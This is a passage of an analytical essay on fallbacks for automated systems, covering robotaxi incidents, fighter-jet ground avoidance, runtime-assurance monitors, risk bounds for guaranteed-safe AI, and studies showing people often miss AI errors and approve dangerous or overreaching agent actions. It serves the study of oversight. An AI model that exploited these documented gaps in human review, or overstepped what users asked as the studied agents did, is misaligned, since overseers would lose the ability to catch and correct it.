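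The car's body partly hid her from the lidar, its laser sensors, at the moment of impact. However, a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software had also been tracking her seconds earlier, but it failed to work out from this information that she was under the car. One of the commissioned reports accepted that alert human drivers would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

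Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds, but it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for them, and that an automated car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He suggested that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its cars had been criticised for blocking traffic. Waiting would have added to congestion, but that matters much less than the safety of someone who may be trapped.

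Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars because it could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash, according to the NHTSA recall notice. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Regulators said this was partly because the company had not told them about the dragging.

### Help from a distance

The staff who connected to the Cruise car were providing remote assistance, a form of human fallback. A driverless car that is uncertain how to proceed sends a query to an operations centre, and a person responds with information, advice or approval. The automation normally continues to steer and brake. The title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) sums up the company's view of this role. Tesla is an exception, because its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based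 on answers from seven companies.

Remote staff have some advantages over the driver of a Level 2 car. They do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, because the car contacts them when it needs help. The car can often stop before contacting them, so nobody has to brake within 2 seconds. But they see the scene through cameras and a network, and they start out knowing little about what happened before the request. If the car misclassifies a situation and detects no problem, it may not request help. Remote assistance is therefore no better than a takeover request at dealing with an undetected exit.

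Network delays also matter. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 milliseconds for its overseas staff. At 25 mph, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. Such a delay is a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but a minor one for someone responding to a query from a stationary car.

A driver looks after one car, while remote staff look after many. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or about one for every 43 cars. This is enough if the cars need help rarely and at different times. If they all need it together, the last car in the queue waits for

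*longest wait = cars asking at once × time per answer ÷ staff on duty*

If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 staff can answer 70 simultaneous questions in 30 seconds but need about 7 minutes to answer 1,000. A car that needs another answer at the next junction rejoins the queue. The companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help, so outsiders cannot calculate how much spare capacity the companies have.

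### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

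The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported more than 1,500 stalled Waymo cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog for the delays, and it is unclear how many cars lost their connection. In either case, the same outage that darkened the signals and left the cars needing help also made that help harder to get.

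Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the junctions, since the cars could evidently cross them. But the rule that sent so many questions to remote staff was also part of the design. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request separately could easily miss this.

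Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue but would also remove a human check from some of the junctions where the software is least certain. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Mary Cummings, the expert witness in the Benavides case, saw the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote staff.

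### Waymo's incidents in 2026

Remote staff can also cause a safely stopped car to move dangerously. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

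The companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would disregard unsafe advice. In Austin, the car had already acted correctly, but the human agent overrode it. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Human drivers also passed the bus, so the scene may have been confusing, but the agent only had to recognise flashing lights and extended stop arms.

Another case that month was handled better, when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This is close to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise crash.

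Later incidents had more to do with where and how cars stopped. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock and blocked traffic. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a November storm and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo paused its service in the city again.

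By August, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A larger fleet can have more of these incidents even if each car becomes more reliable, so the increase does not show that the fallback is getting worse.

### Fighters that avoid the ground

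The strongest evidence for machine fallbacks comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground, often in undamaged aircraft, because they lose consciousness in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then gives control back to the pilot. The pilot can override the system but does not have to do anything, according to Defence Blog.

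Auto GCAS waits as long as it can because pilots often fly low on purpose, and an early intervention could disrupt an attack or lead them to switch the system off. Air Combat Command says it should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. In its first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack at the "very last possible second", an official told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Uber's software also waited for a person to act, but Auto GCAS intervenes with a strong manoeuvre while there is still time for it to work.

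Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the pilots, a trainee who had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre. Because he was unconscious, a takeover request could not have helped him.

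The laboratory also says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. That would mean it could prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 fatalities, but this estimate relies on figures from one of the system's developers. The count of saves is harder to dispute, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have died. However, it does not show how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily.

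### An aircraft that lands itself

Auto GCAS can return control to a pilot who has recovered, while Garmin's Autoland, first approved in 2020 for a small aircraft, is designed for a pilot who can no longer fly. A passenger can start Autoland with a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, then flies there, warns other aircraft by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

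It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, the day of the San Francisco power cut, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged automatically because lack of oxygen can quickly incapacitate a crew. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

The pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Their company said they chose to leave Autoland on because of the cloud, ice and mountains, and because they did not know why the pressure had failed. The system wrongly announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but this did little harm because landing at a nearby airport was sensible either way. The landing shows that Autoland can work outside tests, but one success is very little evidence of how reliable it is.

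### When a machine can be the fallback

A machine fallback needs a safe state it can reach, sensors that still work, a correct picture of what has happened, and independence from the fault that made it necessary. The cases meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| | Reachable safe state | Working sensors | Correct picture | Independence from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber** | Stopping, if it braked early enough | Yes | No, it misjudged her path | No, with Volvo's system off |
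| **Cruise** | Yes, it had already stopped | Partly | No, it misread the collision | No, the same error set off the pull-over |
| **Waymo, power cut** | Doubtful, in live lanes | Yes | Mostly | No, the outage also overloaded remote staff |
| **Auto GCAS** | A climb away from the ground | Yes | Yes, in the saves | Yes, the pilot had failed |
| **Autoland** | A runway | Yes | Wrong about the pilots, but harmlessly | Yes, the cabin pressure had failed |

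Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on its surroundings. One robotaxi waiting at a junction is usually just a nuisance, but hundreds waiting at once can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. A company therefore has to judge the fallback for the whole fleet as well as for each car. The cars that ran out of charge on 4 July also had no power to move somewhere better.

The two aviation systems require relatively little information. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's path and the height of the ground, both of which it can measure or look up. The Cruise car had to interpret a collision between two cars and a person, which is much harder. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a stationary car can usually stay where it is when the situation is unclear.

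Independence matters because a fallback is useful only if it works when the main system has failed:

*chance that both fail = chance that the main system fails × chance that the fallback fails in the same event*

A fallback that works 999 times out of 1,000 in separate tests may still fail almost every time it is needed if the same event disables both it and the main system. Auto GCAS and Autoland are less exposed to this problem, largely because they back up a person, and whatever makes a pilot faint will not usually damage the navigation computer. A backup for an automated system may share that system's sensors, software or mistaken assumptions.

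Machine fallback is difficult when ice disables an airliner's airspeed sensors in cruise. The aircraft cannot stop, the autopilot needs those sensors, and the computers cannot determine which speed reading, if any, is correct. A ground-avoidance system would not help at 35,000 ft, and an automatic landing would normally need the missing airspeed data.

A simpler fallback might still have worked for Air France 447. A computer could have applied the official pitch-and-power procedure, because the aircraft measured pitch with gyroscopes, which do not depend on the Pitot probes. Some later airliners, including the Boeing 787, can also estimate speed from the angle of attack.

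Fixed pitch and power settings would not be safe indefinitely, because the right settings change with the aircraft's weight and altitude, and severe turbulence could upset them. But a machine would have had to keep Air France 447 steady for only about a minute, until the airspeed readings returned and it could hand control back to the pilots or the autopilot.

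## What a safety guarantee promises when a person is the fallback

Auto GCAS and Autoland use a machine to back up a person. A safety guarantee with a human fallback reverses these roles. Developers show that an AI system is safe under stated conditions and rely on a person outside them. The total risk can be thousands of times higher than the guaranteed figure because most of it arises after the system leaves those conditions.

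### Proof within a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argued that testing alone could not justify enough confidence in AI systems and proposed equipping them with quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may produce a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Either result depends on the world model, so if a self-driving car's model leaves out fog, the guarantee does not cover driving in fog.

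Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", and they give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With an *ε* of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, that is only 37 per cent. The figure is so low because the formula leaves out the chance of a good fallback response after the model fails, which a more useful bound has to include.

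Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model, partly because engineers can build a monitor only for an assumption they have identified. The proposal calls for such monitors at runtime, and for a backup system that takes over when an assumption fails.

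### Runtime assurance and Simplex

Engineers already use this combination of monitor and backup, which they call runtime assurance, in systems such as Auto GCAS. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller that does the ordinary work and a separate mechanism that overrides it when necessary. Engineers need to verify only the overriding mechanism, so the primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

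In the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified backup. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified program, which cannot add, delete or alter items, tries first. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, a slow, verified program sorts it. The final answer is always correct, however badly the fast program behaves.

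A vehicle cannot undo a bad manoeuvre, so its monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover after the next command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has elaborate flight-control software and a simpler backup based on the older 747's. The elaborate software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can stabilise.

### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not crashed, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup before the system leaves the region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the region by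 a margin based on how fast the system can change and how long the controller's time step is.

A person needs a much larger margin because the system keeps moving throughout the takeover time. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, a driver can stop it only if

*distance > speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

For an obstacle 100 metres away and braking of 7 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop is:

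| Fallback | Delay before braking | Highest recoverable speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic brakes that act at once | 0 seconds | 84 mph |
| Driver with the average takeover time | 2.72 seconds | 51 mph |
| Slow driver | 7 seconds | 28 mph |

In the earlier illustration of takeover times, about 1 per cent of drivers needed more than 7 seconds, so a designer who wants to cover nearly everyone must plan for something close to the bottom row.

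Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, made a similar calculation for a small aircraft with a cheap, uncertified autopilot and a human pilot as the backup. In their simplified model, the aircraft could only roll, and it was safe as long as it banked no more than 90 degrees. Their equations give the fastest roll from which an aircraft already banked at 60 degrees can recover:

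| Pilot's response | Fastest recoverable roll |
|---|---|
| None, so the roll dies away naturally | 60 degrees per second |
| Full opposite control after 0.5 seconds | 83 degrees per second |
| Full opposite control at once | 118 degrees per second |

A half-second delay removes about 60 per cent of the pilot's contribution. The surprised airline pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment took 4.1 seconds to respond to a stall. With that delay, the limit in this model falls back to about 60 degrees per second, so the pilot adds almost nothing.

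Switching earlier gives the person more time but causes more unnecessary handovers, which drivers may dismiss as false alarms. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS measured when pilots would pull up from a dive and decided that an automatic rescue should begin with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A machine can work within that margin, but the average driver in takeover experiments needs almost twice as long just to begin responding.

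A larger recoverable region also gives the main controller more freedom. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex to protect a mobile robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. They calculated safe regions for the current context while the robot was running and switched between several verified backups. The robot remained safe when they introduced faults. Calculating such regions for a human backup would require a reliable model of how people respond, but takeover experiments show that people's responses vary widely.

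### Whether a person can be the verified part

In runtime assurance, the backup, or recovery function, has to be the most trustworthy component. *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, nevertheless allows a person to act as either the unverified function or the recovery function. It also defines a recovery function as "assured", meaning there is sufficient evidence of its rigour. Sha, by contrast, lists human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a patient who controls a painkiller pump, and the whole system has to be safe whatever the patient does.

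Skoog and Hook cited the pilot's training and certification as evidence, and said the pilot must also have enough time to react. The time requirement is sound, but qualifications are weak evidence of how someone will handle a rare failure. The pilots of Air France 447 were qualified, as were those who struggled to navigate in Casner and colleagues' simulator.

A guaranteed-safe AI system with a human fallback would have the same difficulty, because its world model would have to include the person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check every one. If the set includes a pilot raising the nose during a stall, a proof that relies on the pilot to recover will fail. If the set omits that behaviour, the proof assumes that pilots won't do it, although a pilot did on Air France 447. The practical alternative is to estimate the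 probability that the person fails and include it in the system's total probability of failure.

### The combined bound

The total depends on five quantities. The values here are illustrative:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Guaranteed maximum harm rate inside the envelope | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| *r* | Rate at which the system leaves the envelope | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| *m* | Chance that the monitor misses an exit | 0.01 |
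| *c* | Chance that a missed exit causes harm | 0.5 |
| *f* | Chance that a warned person fails | 0.05 |

Operation inside the envelope contributes at most *e*. After an exit, the monitor either misses it, with probability *m*, or warns the person, with probability 1 − *m*. A missed exit causes harm with probability *c*. A warned person fails with probability *f*, and the bound cautiously treats every such failure as harmful. The average harm per exit is therefore at most *mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*, and multiplying by the exit rate gives

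*harm rate ≤ e + r[mc + (1 − m)f]*

The formula holds even if the monitor's misses and the person's failures are not independent, because *c* applies only to missed exits and *f* only to detected ones. But it assumes that false alarms do no harm, and a warning that comes too late for recovery has to count as a miss.

With the values in the table, the part in brackets is 0.005 + 0.0495 = 0.0545. The total is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one harmful event every 183,000 hours. That is more than 5,000 times *e*, which would allow one event in a billion hours. The guaranteed part contributes only 0.02 per cent of the total, so even a perfect proof, with *e* equal to zero, would barely reduce it.

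This matters because proofs are likely to become easier to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, describes a toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified artefacts at unprecedented speed. Such tools can reduce *e* and help engineers verify monitors and backups, but they cannot verify the person who acts as the fallback.

The value of *f* is not especially pessimistic, because the airspeed failures that other crews survived do not rule out a failure rate of one in five, which would raise the total to about 20,000 times *e*. Even with a perfect monitor, a warned person would have to fail less than about once in 100,000 exits for exits to add no more risk than *e* itself. By the earlier sample-size calculation, showing this would require about 300,000 people to each face a surprise failure and all handle it successfully.

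### Where the accidents fit

Air France 447 was a failure of the warned person, which *f* measures. That measure depends on the failure messages, the training and the flight directors as well as the pilots' ability, so a manufacturer can reduce *f* by redesigning the cockpit.

The fatal Tesla crashes in Florida and the Ford crashes both count toward *m*. In Florida, Autopilot was outside its intended domain and never acted on that, so *m* was effectively 1 for road type. The Fords were on approved roads but encountered stationary cars that their automation could not handle. Whether this counts as an exit depends on how the manufacturer defines the envelope. If the definition covers only road and speed, the Ford crashes happened inside the envelope, and any guarantee for the whole envelope would have been false.

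Driver monitoring affects *c*, the chance that a missed exit causes harm, because an attentive driver may notice a hazard that the car does not. Based on the crash rate in the Volvo track test, *c* would be about 0.28 for drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. It would presumably be much higher for drivers who were allowed to read.

Some accidents could be counted under either *m* or *f*. A manufacturer could record the brief chirp of the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver as a successful detection and report a low *m*, but *f* would then have to include all the officers who never noticed the change. The Uber system recognised the emergency but alerted the operator too late, so this counts as a missed exit under the bound.

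### Rarer exits and less practice

Bainbridge's argument implies that *r* and *f* are connected. If engineers make exits rarer, people get less practice and may fail more often when one happens. Total risk can still fall, as these combinations show, with the other values unchanged:

| Exits | Chance that a warned person fails | Harm per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 5% | 5.5 |
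| 1 in 20,000 hours | 15% | 7.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 5% | 0.55 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 20% | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 55% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 100% | 10 |

Total risk falls if exits become rarer by a larger factor than harm per exit increases. If exits become ten times rarer, total risk falls unless *f* rises from 5 to about 55 per cent. If exits only halve while *f* triples, as in the second row, total risk rises. Since *f* cannot exceed 100 per cent, harm per exit can grow at most 18-fold in this example, so making exits more than 18 times rarer must lower total risk.

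That conclusion holds only while *m* and *c* stay the same. Engineers will probably eliminate the predictable exits first and leave the strange ones, which monitors are more likely to miss and people find harder to handle. If exits become ten times rarer but *m* and *f* both rise to 0.5 and *c* to 0.9, the harm rate increases to 7 per million hours. Total harm can also rise if the improvement persuades people to use the system for many more hours.

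Lost practice is a weaker objection when exits are already very rare. At one exit per 10,000 hours, someone who uses the system for 1,000 hours a year encounters one every ten years on average. That is too seldom to keep anyone in practice, so *f* depends mostly on training and design.

### How often monitors miss an exit

Recent research offers several ways to reduce *m*, though it is still hard to measure. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) classify monitors by whether they check the operating conditions, the similarity of an input to the training data, or signs of abnormal behaviour in the model's internal states and outputs. They demonstrated the scheme on software that detects runways during landing.

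These checks would catch different failures. A check on operating conditions could have rejected the Florida highways before either driver switched on Autopilot. A check on outputs might have detected that Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. All of them might have missed the stationary Honda in San Antonio, since a stopped car at night is within the mapped domain and may resemble the training data.

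Some conditions are also invisible to sensors. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for agents built on large language models, gives the example of a robot that can physically navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours, a rule that a camera would not reveal. In this architecture, each layer's guarantee is an assumption for the next, so leaving the operational design domain invalidates every later guarantee.

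According to *CUBICS* (2026), most monitors report only whether a constraint has been violated and give no probability of failure. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues tried to supply such probabilities in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021). Their monitors estimate how likely each assumption behind a proof is to still hold, and a formula combines these estimates into one confidence level for the guarantee. The estimates are calibrated so that assumptions given a 90 per cent chance of holding do hold about 90 per cent of the time. In tests on a simple car-control problem and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate predicted safety failures better than the individual monitors did.

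*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that developers set measurable detection requirements early in design. But they can measure *m* only for the kinds of exit they think to test. Tests of the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm, for example, could have shown a low miss rate without covering the one case that mattered. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models with measurable errors and detect deviations as they operate. This could reveal some exits that nobody listed in advance.

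Detection also has to lead to action in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for every monitored condition. It also warns that monitors can fail because of stale information, wrong thresholds or too many alerts. A threshold that catches more exits usually produces more false alarms. People who receive many false alarms may stop responding, so lowering *m* this way can raise *f*.

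### Verified shutdown and its limits

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that the fallback need not be a person. The guarantee can include a verified shutdown, so that the system moves itself to a safe state when an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for self-driving cars. The car would meet a full specification in expected scenarios, and in other scenarios a backup that relies on weaker assumptions about the environment would maintain a smaller core specification.

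In the example, if a shutdown replaces the person and fails only once in a million exits, the total risk falls from 5.5 to 0.5 per million hours. That is still 500 times *e*, and nearly all of it comes from exits that the monitor misses, which never trigger the shutdown.

A time limit could help when a monitor fails to detect that a system has left the conditions its safety guarantee covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers approve a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless they verify it again. This can prevent only harm that takes longer than the approved period to develop, so it wouldn't help a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

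Critics can answer that some tasks have no safe stopping point. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that disabling a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be unsafe. They also list an AI system that designs interventions to stabilise the climate as a possible application. If such an intervention were holding temperatures down, stopping it suddenly would let the warming return.

A machine that cannot simply stop may still have a safe backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aeroplane can circle in a safe holding pattern and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Fuel limits how long an aeroplane can circle, but even half an hour would give a person far more time than most of the takeovers in the accident record allowed. A human fallback is much easier to justify when the machine can keep the situation stable for that long, because the person can work out what has happened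 before taking control. Without such a holding state, the guarantee still depends on how quickly and how well a person responds.

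## People as the fallback for AI models and agents

Many AI systems have an even better holding state than a circling aeroplane, because a model that gives advice, or an agent that writes software, can usually stop and wait with little harm. (An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages.) Waiting removes the time pressure that made many takeovers in cars difficult, but the person must still notice that something is wrong, understand it and have the skill to correct it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people often fail to notice problems even when they aren't rushed.

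### Endoscopists with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether doctors who had grown used to this help found fewer adenomas without it.

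Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The lower detection rate was still associated with the software's introduction after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

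The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months.

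The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent from before the software arrived. This adds to the doubt, because a change in the patients or the workload would explain a fall in both groups more easily than lost skill would. However, the AI may have made up for only part of the lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

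A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. The confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, so the trial does not rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

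The two results may also be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have been less vigilant without it. A human fallback is more like the Polish doctors, because the person takes over from a system that normally works. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the study's result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and attend to other things. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

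The evidence is firmer for people who have yet to learn a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. According to a summary published by the AI company Anthropic, those with AI scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and those without it scored 67 per cent. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. The AI group was not significantly faster either. For AI, Bainbridge's worry that a later generation of operators will never acquire the manual skill therefore seems better supported than her worry that experts will lose it.

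### Whether people catch a model's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors' reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

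All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult it, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice but doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

People seem to resist bad advice more when they have already made up their minds. *What is Human in Judgment? (2026)* tested people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public, who made an identification before they saw the AI's suggestion. They switched to a wrong suggestion in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took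 extra work.

People may do better in ordinary practice than in these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments in their notes. But the trial did not include planted errors, so it could not measure how many the doctors would have caught.

Programmers who supervise an agent face both visible and silent failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check with a comment that exposed the fault, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

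Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent, and in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An announced disconnection and an undetected exit differ in the same way. Skill in Python helped, with advanced programmers resolving 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with agents did not. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure may briefly sharpen attention, though there were too few cases to establish it.

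### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not in itself mean that oversight has failed, because most commands are safe. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents.

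To measure what people miss, a research vendor working for Anthropic ran a study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action individually blocked about 60 per cent of the overreaching actions. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "never" or "ask" for deleting things, and blocked about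 40 per cent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

| Experiment | How often something was wrong | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving each action | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
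| Anthropic, dangerous command | One request in a session | 13.6% |

The people and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the order is what we would expect from research on rare hazards. In real use, dangerous requests are probably much rarer than one per session. A permission request that appears before every routine action also gives no warning of danger. It resembles the message in early Teslas that told drivers to hold the wheel, which drivers learned to clear with a touch.

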